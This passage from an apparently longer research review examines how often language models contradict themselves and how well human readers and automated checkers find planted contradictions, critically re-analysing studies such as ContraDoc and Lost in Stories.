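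Their definition is strict. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time would give it 15 times in a row only about 21 percent of the time, so most such errors would not count as self-consistent. Yet a test that compares only two samples would usually miss the error, because they would agree 82 percent of the time if the model's other answers were all correct.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that treats variation between samples as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The scores on self-consistent errors were low largely because those errors were selected for not varying, which left no variation to detect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a fairer test, which used questions about common misconceptions without selecting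 for consistency. A similar detector scored only 0.58 on those questions.

One remedy is to ask a different model. A larger Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which one Qwen model had made a self-consistent error. Rewording the question also helps. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* examined questions that two small open models had answered wrongly, and some rewording or change of settings produced the right answer for 62 percent of them. For 36 percent, every attempt failed and no answer expressed doubt. That share fell to 4 percent when the instructions allowed the models to answer "I don't know", mostly because their answers then expressed uncertainty. Even when every attempt fails, the wrong answers can differ, as the three wrong birthdays did, so these percentages don't show how many errors repeated sampling would miss.

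### Repeated sampling with newer models

Later studies repeat a whole question instead of hiding part of a sentence, so their rates can't be compared with the 17.7 percent. They also have to compare the meanings of answers, because newer systems almost never give the same answer word for word. In *Ask Again* (2026), fewer than one in a thousand pairs of answers to the same question from ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity were identical.

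True-or-false questions avoid this difficulty, since the two verdicts contradict each other under the strict definition. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had supported each of more than 700 scientific hypotheses. Its accuracy was 76.5 percent in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025, but its verdicts were consistent for only 73 percent of the hypotheses. It recognised false hypotheses just 16.4 percent of the time, so many of its consistent verdicts on those were probably wrong.

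Current models do better on open questions that have a clear answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) put 175 questions to 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, 20 times each. Another Claude model sorted the replies into positions, counting two positions as different if no single speaker could sincerely hold both. Depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of questions.

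Asking a question 20 times is much more likely to reveal a contradiction than asking it twice. If one reply in 20 disagrees with the rest, only 19 of the 190 possible pairs conflict, or 10 percent. If the least consistent model gave just one conflicting reply on each of the 29 percent of questions where it was inconsistent, two randomly chosen replies to the same question would conflict on only about 3 percent of all questions.

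The choice of questions also kept the rates low. Graham and colleagues note that a coherent speaker can give conflicting answers to an ambiguous question, or to one where it has no preference, so they chose short questions with high stakes or an obvious answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Few models should waver on that, so the result is little evidence of how consistently they recall obscure birth dates. The test did find serious inconsistency in models the researchers had further trained on narrow data. GPT-4.1 gave compatible descriptions of itself all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

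In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 questions that real users had asked about digital security and ran each one ten times. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0 percent of them, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4 percent and Claude 4.7 on 92.2 percent. A question counted as consistent if an automatic agreement score, averaged over all 45 pairs of replies, was above 0.5, so it could pass even if some pairs contradicted each other. When asked whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 wrote in one run that it guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

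Llama 4 was the most consistent model in that study, at 97.4 percent, but it had the lowest average quality, 6.7 out of 10 compared with 8.7 for GPT 5.5. Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared twelve answers from each model on each of 93 items in legal documents. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times on 76 items and was wrong on six of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on 77 items and was wrong on eleven of them.

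## How many planted contradictions readers and models find

The recall of 0.09 for single readers of machine-written news is only a rough figure, because nobody knows how many contradictions a generated text contains. Researchers avoid this problem by planting contradictions in a text they believe to be consistent. They change or add a sentence so that it conflicts with another, then count how many of these changes a reader or a program reports.

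Precision is harder to measure with planted contradictions, because the text may already have contained others. If a reader marks one of those, that correct answer counts as a false alarm.

### Students searching for contradictions

By 1982, psychologists were planting contradictions in texts to learn whether readers notice when they have failed to understand something. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short texts about the Black Death, currency devaluation and political media. The students knew that some texts contained contradictions and that searching for them was part of their task. An experimenter first read a practice text aloud and pointed out two contradictions in it. When students found a contradiction in the later texts, they wrote down the numbers of the two conflicting sentences and explained the conflict.

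The conflicting sentences were always next to each other at the end of the text, and the students could reread them as often as they liked. In the media text, one sentence describes "unexplained vacillations in party affiliation" and frequent changes in people's preferred candidate. The next explains "this stability in the opinions of the electorate."

Glenberg and colleagues had half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs. They also varied the wording of the last sentence. One version refers to "This stability", as if the reader already knows about it. The other presents the stability as a new conclusion, with confusion possibly keeping citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". Each student read one text with each wording and one without a contradiction. The table shows how many of the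 47 students in each group found the contradiction.

| Conflicting information | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as already known | 42 (89%) | 30 (64%) |
| Presented as new | 32 (68%) | 18 (38%) |

Most of the students who missed a contradiction were confident that they had understood the text. After each text they rated their understanding from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4. With three paragraphs and new information, 24 of the 47 students did so, or 51 percent. (The paper's discussion treats 51 percent as the share who missed the contradiction. That share was 62 percent, because another five students missed it and gave a low rating.)

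Students missed contradictions more often in the longer texts, and they also raised more false alarms. They reported contradictions in 30 percent of the three-paragraph texts that had none, compared with 17 percent of the one-paragraph texts. Greater caution about reporting contradictions therefore doesn't explain the lower detection rate in the longer texts.

The researchers propose that readers try to connect each sentence to something they have already read. When the grammar presents information as known, readers look for the earlier statement it refers to and notice the contradiction if the two don't match. When the grammar presents it as new, they add it without looking for an earlier statement to check it against. A longer text also gives readers more places to connect a sentence, some of which don't expose the contradiction. Glenberg and colleagues explain readers' confidence by proposing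 that they assume they are following a text until something goes wrong, so a contradiction they never noticed gives them no reason to doubt their understanding.

The result for known and new information is weaker than it looks because some of the "new" versions barely contradict the sentence before. In the Black Death text, landlords are left with far fewer serfs. The "new" version then says that the feudal bond broke and the number of available workers rose, which could also be true if former serfs were now looking for paid work. The "known" version says that the number of serfs increased, which directly contradicts the earlier sentence. Students may have missed more of the "new" contradictions because they were weaker. The effect of the extra paragraphs doesn't have this problem, since the conflicting sentences were the same in both groups.

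Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, studied what readers remember of conflicting statements. Their subjects read short paragraphs containing contradictions, and many didn't notice them. In a later recall test, those who had missed the contradiction often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with a model of comprehension in which readers build an overall interpretation of a text and give more weight to its important statements. This is normal, but in the simulation, readers who miss contradictions trust their interpretation or their prior beliefs so strongly that the statement that doesn't fit is lost.

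Forgetting can't fully explain why readers miss contradictions, though. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, a set of studies of schoolchildren, even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies. When questioned, the children remembered the information well and could draw the necessary inferences.

### Two novelists and 1,000 errors

The lowest human score comes from a much newer experiment with fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker for long stories using o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. To test it, they had Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each of five categories. Two professional web novelists studied the categories and read every story independently. For each error they found, they copied out the two conflicting passages, chose a category and explained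 the problem.

| Kind of error | Found by the novelists, on average | Found by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 24.2% | 60.5% |
| Facts and details | 6.8% | 62.5% |
| Narration and style | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| Timeline and plot | 20.3% | 60.0% |
| World and setting | 9.0% | 57.0% |
| All errors | 13.9% | 55.0% |

The checker was also more precise. Of the errors it reported, 88 percent matched a planted one, compared with 66 percent for the novelists. The gap was widest in the facts and details category, which includes errors such as a character's eyes changing colour between chapters. A person reading for the story has little reason to memorise eye colours, but a program can compare every description of a character.

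In the paper's table, the novelists found an average of 138.5 errors, a recall of 13.9 percent, but the text gives 171 errors and 17.1 percent. The text most likely reports the better of the two novelists, in which case the other found 106. It can't be reporting their combined total, because its F1 of 0.281 implies about 46 false alarms, while the table gives an average of 71.5 for each novelist. The text's recall also varies more across the categories, from 4.5 to 31.5 percent, than the table's averages do, as one would expect from one person's scores. Either way, the table implies that the two novelists together found at most 277 of the 1,000 errors.

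A bigger problem is that the novelists had little time. They earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. If they worked ten hours a day, they spent six minutes on each story, including time to copy out passages and write explanations. A typical adult can read about 1,400 words in six minutes, at around 240 words a minute. Li, Guo and colleagues don't give the length of these stories, but the prompts in their main test specify 8,000 to 10,000 words, and the same Qwen model wrote about 5,400 on average. Reading 200 stories of that length once would take about 75 hours. Unless the test stories were much shorter, the novelists must have skimmed them. Their score is evidence of what low-paid readers find in a quick reading, and a careful editor with a day per manuscript would presumably do better.

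The researchers also don't report that anyone checked whether the planted errors were actually in the stories. A model asked to write a story with five specific errors may leave one out or write it so vaguely that nobody would consider it an error. If this happened with 200 of the 1,000 errors, the novelists' recall would rise to 17.3 percent and the checker's to 68.8 percent, which is still about four times as high. Missing or vague errors could make both scores too low, but they would have to be very unevenly distributed to explain the difference between the scores.

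Some of the errors, such as shifts in tone, changes in writing style and dropped plot threads, aren't self-contradictions, because they don't make any two statements in the story conflict. Some of the novelists' false alarms, however, may have been real contradictions that nobody planted, since the checker found about one unplanned error in every four stories by the same model.

### ContraDoc

In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) verified their contradictions more carefully. They started from news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of 100 to 2,200 tokens, which a person can read in a few minutes. GPT-4 picked out statements in each document, wrote a contradictory version of each and then reworded it so that it differed from the original by more than a few words. A program either added the new sentence to the document or replaced the original with it. Replacement can create a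 contradiction because other sentences in the document may still depend on the original.

Two filters removed clumsy edits. A language model had to assign the edited document a probability only slightly lower than the original's, and another program had to classify the new sentence as fitting naturally between the sentences on either side. Two annotators then saw each remaining document with the suspected contradiction highlighted, and the researchers kept the document only if both annotators confirmed the contradiction. The researchers reviewed disputed cases. This left 449 documents with a contradiction, 271 made by replacing a sentence and 178 by inserting one, and the researchers added 442 documents without a contradiction.

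The annotators sorted the contradictions into eight types, and a document could have more than one type. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 included the changed sentence among five sentences it suspected when the researchers told it that the document contained a contradiction.

| Type | Example of a conflicting pair | Documents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney / never donated it | 87 | 85.1% |
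| Numeric | all donors are 20 to 45 / one donor is 70 | 65 | 87.7% |
| Content | she gave it to a stranger / to a close friend | 288 | 74.7% |
| Opinion | a doctor praises a project / dislikes it | 101 | 61.4% |
| Emotion | a team searches for a boy worriedly / happily | 86 | 50.0% |
| Factual | a road is in New York / in California | 54 | 66.7% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married / are siblings | 25 | 72.0% |
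| Causal | someone slams a door / and it opens | 36 | 55.6% |

GPT-4 did best on contradictions involving negation and numbers, which de Marneffe and colleagues had put in their easier category fifteen years earlier. Many of the emotional conflicts count as contradictions only under the loose definition, because a character's mood can change.

GPT-4 was better at finding contradictions whose halves were farther apart, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It found 89.0 percent of those with halves more than four sentences apart, 63.2 percent of the closer ones and 50.7 percent of those within a single sentence. Li, Raheja and Kumar suspect that the type of contradiction matters more than the distance. Stories, for instance, contain many of the emotional conflicts that GPT-4 found hard. The scoring rule may also contribute, because the model got credit for naming the changed sentence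 even if it didn't identify the other half of the contradiction. It could therefore succeed without connecting two distant passages.

Models did much worse when they had to decide whether a document contained a contradiction. All four 2023 models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing when asked for only a yes or no. GPT-3.5 rarely answered yes and identified only 0.2 percent of the contradictory documents. When the question also asked for the conflicting sentences, GPT-4 answered yes for 39 percent of the contradictory documents and named the right sentence in nine out of ten of those. Llama 2 answered yes to almost everything but named the right sentence only 14.5 percent of the time, so a correct yes alone is weak evidence that a model found the contradiction.

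People who hadn't worked on the data set did the same task on 150 documents, half of which contained a contradiction. One person read each document. The readers reported a contradiction in 27 of the 75 contradictory documents and correctly identified it in 20 of the 75 (27 percent). They also reported a contradiction in 10 of the 75 consistent documents. GPT-4 identified 26 contradictions in the same set. Li, Raheja and Kumar conclude that GPT-4 can outperform humans at this task, but a difference of six documents could easily be due to chance.

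In January 2026, Tan and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In one version, they asked it about each document several times and combined the answers. It flagged 78.7 percent of the contradictory documents, about twice GPT-4's share, but also 29.7 percent of the consistent ones, compared with roughly 5 percent for GPT-4. Part of the improvement in recall therefore came from a greater tendency to flag any document.

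As with the DECODE detector, most of GPT-4o's alarms would be false if contradictions were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents, or one in 20, contain a contradiction. At GPT-4o's rates, a program would correctly flag about 39 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 282 of the other 950, so only 12 percent of its alarms would be right. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and may have much better rates on this test.

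### Retrieved documents and legal documents

Chatbots increasingly look up documents before they answer, and the documents may disagree. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, built a test for this with conflicts written by Claude 3 Sonnet. Some conflicts were inside one document and some were between two. In a third kind, called conditional, two documents conflict only because of what a third adds. For example, one document describes a family that always takes tropical holidays in winter, another describes the same family enjoying skiing every winter, and a third adds that they take only one holiday a year.

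Two experts read a sample of 140 planted conflicts. They marked 84 of the 100 ordinary ones as contradictions, but only 17 of the 40 conditional ones. The researchers reviewed the 16 ordinary ones the experts hadn't marked and judged them all to be contradictions. They take the results as evidence that the planted conflicts are subtle enough for experts to miss.

Some of the conditional conflicts may not be real. In one published example, the first two documents are identical and describe a painter called David C. The third says that he devotes his entire professional life to a single pursuit. Two identical descriptions can't rule each other out, and a painter whose only pursuit is painting fits all three documents. Even the holiday example isn't a contradiction if the family lives near a ski slope. Experts who didn't mark cases like these were right, so the figure of 17 out of 40 reflects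 both conflicts the experts missed and planted conflicts that weren't real. The 84 percent figure could overstate the experts' ability, because they saw only documents that were supposed to contain conflicts. Someone who said yes every time would have scored 100 percent.

In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in policies and contracts for a fictional aerospace company. They used three prompts to have a model choose an important factual sentence, write a direct contradiction of it, and work the contradiction into the document, preferably far from the original sentence. In one pair, unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information is a breach of an agreement from March 1, 2024 according to one sentence, but only from May 15 according to the other. Human reviewers who read whole documents rated them highly for fluency and coherence, and detected the contradictions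 in only 43 percent of cases.

In another part of the project, annotators judged pairs of passages that software had picked out, along with pairs that the researchers had planted. They gave the same answer for 96.0 percent of pairs from within a document (kappa 0.914) and 94.8 percent of pairs from different documents (kappa 0.828). They also rejected pairs that only looked contradictory. For example, the software flagged a contradiction between a passage in which summaries go automatically to the opposing party's lawyers after submission and one in which two named officials must approve the summaries before submission. The annotators correctly saw that both rules could apply.

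### Finding a contradiction and confirming one

In the legal study, reviewers missed more than half of the contradictions, while annotators judging the same kind of material agreed on almost every pair. People often miss a contradiction in a whole document but are good at confirming it when shown both halves. In ContraDoc, two annotators confirmed each highlighted contradiction, while unaided readers found about a quarter of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers discarded documents in which the annotators saw no valid contradiction, which guaranteed a perfect confirmation rate. The high figures in the legal study measure only agreement between annotators.

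The reading experiment in *Text validation* avoids both problems. When subjects judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read, they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When a further experiment presented the same sentences as explicit questions, people were about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. They evidently had the information they needed but had not compared the new sentence with it while reading. A direct question forces that comparison, as does a pair of highlighted sentences.

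GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in ContraDoc. It identified 35.6 percent of the contradictions when it had to decide whether there was one, and 70.2 percent when it knew there was one and could name five suspects. Given one half of the contradiction and asked for the other, it was right 77.2 percent of the time. (The five guesses account for some of the second figure, since picking five sentences at random would succeed 16 percent of the time.)

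The difference suggests dividing the work, with software proposing pairs and people judging them. The software can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few contradictions. The simplest detector that Mantravadi and colleagues tried, a small program trained for natural language inference, caught 82 percent of the contradictions in their collection, though only 37 percent of the pairs it reported within documents were contradictions. An annotator who can reliably reject the false pairs would end up with far more real contradictions than the reviewers who read the documents unaided. The annotator wouldn't see the contradictions that the software misses, so researchers still need planted ones to measure how many it misses.

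### Planted errors and natural ones

Recall on planted contradictions is a good estimate of recall on natural ones only if both are equally easy to find. Li, Raheja and Kumar concede that their edits don't always resemble the mistakes people make. A planted contradiction is usually a single changed sentence in an otherwise consistent text. Everything else still supports the original version, which may make the changed sentence stand out. When a model instead accidentally changes a character's age mid-story, later sentences may follow the new age, giving readers several chances to notice.

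Selection methods can make planted contradictions harder or easier to find. Fluency filters remove edits that sound odd, and so remove a clue that readers might otherwise use. Human verification removes doubtful cases, which leaves contradictions that are clearer than many natural ones. The instructions for writing contradictions can also make them clearer. Mantravadi and colleagues banned words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes" from the planted sentences, although softened or ambiguous statements are common in the contradictions that chatbots produce unprompted.

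GPT-4 wrote ContraDoc's contradictions and then scored best at finding them, and Claude 3 Sonnet did the same in the test by Gokul and colleagues. Each was among the strongest models in its comparison, so this may only reflect ability, but a model might also find its own edits easier to recognise. The story experiment is less open to this problem because one company's model planted the errors and another company's model looked for them.

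Some natural contradictions look exactly like planted ones. Near the end of the results in their paper on readers who overlook contradictions, Glenberg and colleagues write that illusions of knowing were more frequent when the conflicting information was marked as given. But in their abstract, their table and the rest of their discussion, illusions were more frequent when the information was marked as new. Someone apparently wrote one word in place of its opposite.

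Estimates of how many contradictions a natural text contains depend on how closely planted contradictions resemble natural ones. Suppose readers who find 27 percent of planted contradictions mark 20 genuine ones in a collection of generated articles. The collection contains about 75 natural contradictions if they are as easy to find as the planted ones, and about 150 if they are only half as easy to find.

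## Contradictions in long stories and book summaries

*Lost in Stories*, by Li and colleagues, includes an example story in which a character named Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph. Eleven paragraphs later, he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". A reader can see both halves of a contradiction in a news paragraph on one screen, but in a long story the earlier statement may be thousands of words back.

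A 9,000-word story takes about 37 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator looking for contradictions in it has to keep track of who has met whom, what day it is, how far apart the towns are and what the rules of magic allow.

### Summaries read without the book

Researchers first studied contradictions in long texts using summaries of books and films, which take only minutes to read but are long enough for passages far apart to contradict each other. The models they tested are now obsolete.

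In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had three crowd workers mark errors in each of 150 summaries, most of them 35 to 40 sentences long. Workers saw only the summary and read it two to four sentences at a time, marking any problems before moving on. When they marked an inconsistency, they also highlighted the earlier text it conflicted with.

The crowd workers rarely agreed on inconsistencies. A second worker marked only 14 percent of the words that at least one worker had marked as inconsistent, and alpha was 0.13. Merging overlapping marks raised these figures to 23 percent and 0.21. Three of the researchers did little better on a smaller set, with an alpha of 0.18 before merging. The crowd workers agreed much more about characters who appear without an introduction, with an alpha of 0.69, probably because a reader only has to notice an unfamiliar name. A program that Goyal and colleagues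 trained on the marks found just 1 percent of the inconsistencies.

They also recalculated agreement for the news paragraphs that Dou and colleagues had collected. With three readers per paragraph, alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.14 across all the labels. This is further reason to distrust the published agreement figure of 0.87 for self-contradiction.

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries of 100 newly published books instead of the books, which would each take about ten hours to read. The proofreaders highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, and the researchers sorted the questions into eight types of error. In one summary, Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, and the proofreader asked how a mother and son could marry. The summary contradicts itself if Malcolm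 is Cynthia's son, but not if she is Proctor's mother and the brothers share only a father.

A proofreader who hasn't read the book can't tell whether GPT-4 or the novelist caused a confusion in the summary. Checking the summary against the book sometimes resolves this. For example, Chang and colleagues report that GPT-4's summary of the novel *A History of Burning* describes one character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

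GPT-4 produced the summaries in two ways. In one, it went through the book in pieces and updated a running summary. In the other, it summarised the pieces separately and merged the results. Merging reduced the rate of every type of error except inconsistency, which stayed at about one per 100 sentences (1.03, compared with 0.97 for the running summary). With merging, the model summarises later pieces without knowing what came before. Chang and colleagues had worried that this would cause problems, and it may be why inconsistencies didn't fall with the other errors.

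The published rates imply only about 29 inconsistencies in the 100 merged summaries and 37 in the 100 running ones, so the small difference in rates means little. When the proofreaders checked each other's marks, they agreed that 79.7 percent of the marked passages were confusing, but that figure covers all eight error types, not just inconsistencies. Only one person searched each summary for errors, so nobody knows how many inconsistencies they missed.

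### An automated count for 2,000 prompts

To compare many models on much longer texts, Li and colleagues used the automated checker that they had tested against two novelists. They wrote 2,000 story prompts, most for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, including one about a pizza shop manager in Alaska who runs into a moose on a late delivery. The checker searched each story for 19 kinds of error in the same five categories, and had to quote the conflicting passages and explain the problem. The checker produced all the counts below, and no person verified them.

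Longer stories give a model more chances to err, so Li and colleagues calculate a density. If the checker reports $e_{m,i}$ errors in model $m$'s story $i$, which has $w_{m,i}$ words, the density per 10,000 words is

$$d_{m,i} = \frac{e_{m,i}}{w_{m,i}/10{,}000}$$

The model's score is the average over its $N$ stories:

$$\bar{d}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{m,i}$$

The table gives this score for six models. For comparison, the last column divides the average number of errors by the average length.

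| Model | Mean density | Words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 2.64 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 | 1.23 |

Another table in the paper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with a density of 0.302 and an average length of 5,091 words. Most models made more errors in facts and details, or in timeline and plot, than in the other categories. The leading labs have since replaced the models in the top three rows.

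LongAlign-13B, a small model trained to handle long inputs, has a mean density three times its pooled figure because the mean gives every story equal weight, regardless of length. Suppose a model writes one story of 500 words and another of 9,500, with one error in each. Their densities are 20 and about 1.05 errors per 10,000 words, which average 10.5, but the pooled density is only 2. LongAlign-13B wrote fewer than 1,000 words for 91 percent of the prompts and more than 8,000 for about 6 percent, so a single error in one of its short stories could raise its mean density a lot. Its mean density is the highest in the table, but its pooled figure is less than half of MiniMax-M1's.

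Li and colleagues themselves mix the two methods. Their worked example has six errors in five stories totalling 32,800 words, and they divide total errors by total words to get 1.83 errors per 10,000 words. Their own formula gives 1.43.

The checker's count also leaves out repeated errors of the same kind. Wan and Chen (2026) explain in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the released code counts how many of the 19 kinds of error appear in a story. If three characters' eyes change colour, the code counts one appearance error.

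GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same checker, recommends considering a model's error density together with its output length when the model writes much less than the prompt asks for. Li and colleagues also rank models by the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors. This score heavily favors longer stories, so an 8,000-word story with three errors outranks a 1,900-word story with none.

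### Length and distance

In Li and colleagues' results, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Doubling a story's length roughly quadruples the number of sentence pairs. Errors grow more slowly than that, probably because the two sentences in most of the added pairs are unrelated, though the checker may also miss more errors in longer stories.

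Wan and Chen found clear signs of such misses in much longer texts. When a judge model read whole stories by an early version of their writing program, the number of errors it reported per word fell by roughly 40 percent as story length rose from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about as much again from 50,000 to 100,000. A 100,000-word story therefore had about 1.8 times as many reported errors as a 20,000-word one. They concluded that the judge couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text.

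To solve this, they had the judge read the whole story but report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages fell within roughly the last 10,000 words. This keeps the search area about the same size at every story length. Their finished program keeps a record of the characters' current situations, past events and anything the plot has set up but not yet resolved. By the new measure, its stories were not noticeably less consistent at 100,000 words than at 10,000.

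Access to the earlier text also matters. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), GPT-5 wrote stories in instalments and a DeepSeek model judged them. The density was 0.20 when GPT-5 had all of its earlier text in context, and 1.35 when it had only an outline, a running summary and the most recent passage.

Li and colleagues also measured the distance between conflicting passages, as a share of story length, for seven kinds of error. The last column shows the equivalent number of words in a 9,000-word story.

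| Kind of error | Average distance | In a 9,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,790 words |
| Dates and seasons | 29.7% | 2,670 words |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 2,290 words |
| Numbers | 23.8% | 2,140 words |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.4% | 2,110 words |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,100 words |
| Narrative perspective | 4.7% | 420 words |

Li and colleagues take the large distances to mean that models have trouble remembering facts over long stretches of text. But two points chosen at random in a story are, on average, a third of its length apart. Most of the distances in the table are somewhat shorter than that, so they don't show that models are especially likely to contradict distant statements. To test that, researchers would need to know how often a story mentions the same fact again at each distance without contradicting it.

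### How far to trust the judge

Li and colleagues print five of the checker's reports as representative examples, and several are doubtful. One narrator has been hitchhiking since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has done it for "about six years". The first statement means he started in about 1990, so both are true if he is speaking in 1996, but the checker interpreted it as ten years on the road. The checker also flagged an opera house that is a ruin in one passage and full of life in another. The second passage begins "It happened on a night when" and is probably a flashback.

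In the test with planted errors, the checker had a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.550. Multiplying a density by the precision removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds the expected misses. For GPT-5, this gives

$$0.113 \times \frac{0.884}{0.550} \approx 0.18$$

The same correction raises Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 0.49 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.84.

This is only a rough correction, mainly because precision falls when real errors are rare. Each test story was supposed to contain five errors, but the checker reported only 0.09 per GPT-5 story, so even occasional false alarms would make up a large share of the errors it reported. The recall of 0.550 may not hold for natural errors either.

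*Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, published in September 2026, includes a direct comparison with human readers. GPT-5 wrote 36 stories from 12 prompts, using three different methods of recalling earlier text. Two people with backgrounds in narrative analysis read each story in full and decided whether it contained each of the 19 kinds of error, for a total of 684 decisions. Both found the error in 7 cases, neither found it in 666, and they disagreed in 11. Raw agreement was 98.4 percent, but kappa was only 0.55.

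After a coordinator settled the disagreements, five confirmed errors remained. The DeepSeek judge had reported eight errors, of which four were confirmed and four were false alarms, for a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80.

The five confirmed errors are puzzling, because the two readers had agreed on seven. Either the coordinator overruled them at least twice or one of the figures is wrong. Before the coordinator's decisions, the readers had marked 12 and 13 errors, more than the judge. The conclusion that the judge reports too many errors therefore rests on the coordinator's decisions. (The judge's densities for these 12 prompts also match its densities for the full set of 200 to three decimal places, for all three methods. That would be a remarkable coincidence.)

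With only eight reports, the judge's true precision could be from about 16 to 84 percent. If five of every eight reported errors were typically real, GPT-5's error density in Li and colleagues' study would fall from 0.113 to 0.07. The planted-error test, however, suggests raising the density to 0.18.

Changing the judge or its instructions can make a much bigger difference. Wan and Chen report a density of 5.4 for stories of about 10,000 words that GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, wrote in one go. That is 48 times GPT-5's figure, even though both studies count kinds of error. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in judging. *MUSE* (2026) uses yet another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Densities are therefore comparable only within a study.

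For models newer than GPT-5, no published study appears to give a human count of contradictions in long stories. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, on stories that develop step by step as a simulated player chooses what to do. Three judge models voted on whether each step contradicted the story so far. On 120 stories that people also labelled, the majority vote matched the human labels 85.7 percent of the time. This supports the overall method, but the human labels do not provide a separate count for each model. By the judges' count, larger models kept stories going for longer but did not reliably contradict them less.

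### Contradictions on purpose

Fiction writers sometimes contradict themselves deliberately. A narrator who claims to have been at home all evening may later describe the rain outside the victim's house, and the reader is supposed to notice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish surprise endings or delayed information from mistakes. Some of their prompts practically require deception, such as one about two online friends who trick a teammate and then offer "fake apologies".

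A character's false statement or belief doesn't make the story inconsistent. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. Leo still wrongly believes the key is in the drawer. The story would contradict itself if he walked straight to the book without learning of the move. The hitchhiker's "about six years" is also dialogue, so even if the dates did conflict, he could be lying or have miscounted.

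Chen and colleagues try to separate contradiction from change. They count a step as inconsistent only if it conflicts with an established fact about the same thing at the same time and nothing in the step explains the difference. A locked door may be open later if the step says that someone picked the lock, but a twist that the story explains three steps later would still count as a contradiction. Goyal and colleagues' crowd workers faced a similar problem because they marked each part of a summary before reading the next.

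Li and colleagues' results include no human stories, so they don't show how often the judge would flag published fiction. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) compared human and model-written text using a model that detects plot holes. The detector found over 50 percent more plot holes in model-written summaries than in the human originals, and over 100 percent more in modern adaptations of classic stories. If its false alarms are equally common on both kinds of text, the models must have added real plot holes.

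Annotators can avoid some mistakes by finishing the story before they mark anything, and by recording whether the narrator or a character makes each statement. But they shouldn't excuse every conflict as a literary device, because nearly any error could be attributed to an unreliable narrator. If Dorian's eyes change from blue to green, but no character notices and nothing in the plot depends on it, the model has probably failed to keep track of their colour.

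## What contradictions show about how models produce errors

When a story gives Dorian blue eyes in one paragraph and emerald eyes in another, a reader can see the contradiction but not its cause. Both colours may have been likely next words, an earlier slip may have led to this one, or the model may have had the right colour available and failed to use it. Researchers have tested such explanations by measuring token probabilities, editing the text a model has written and comparing its reasoning with its answers.

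### Uncertainty about the next word

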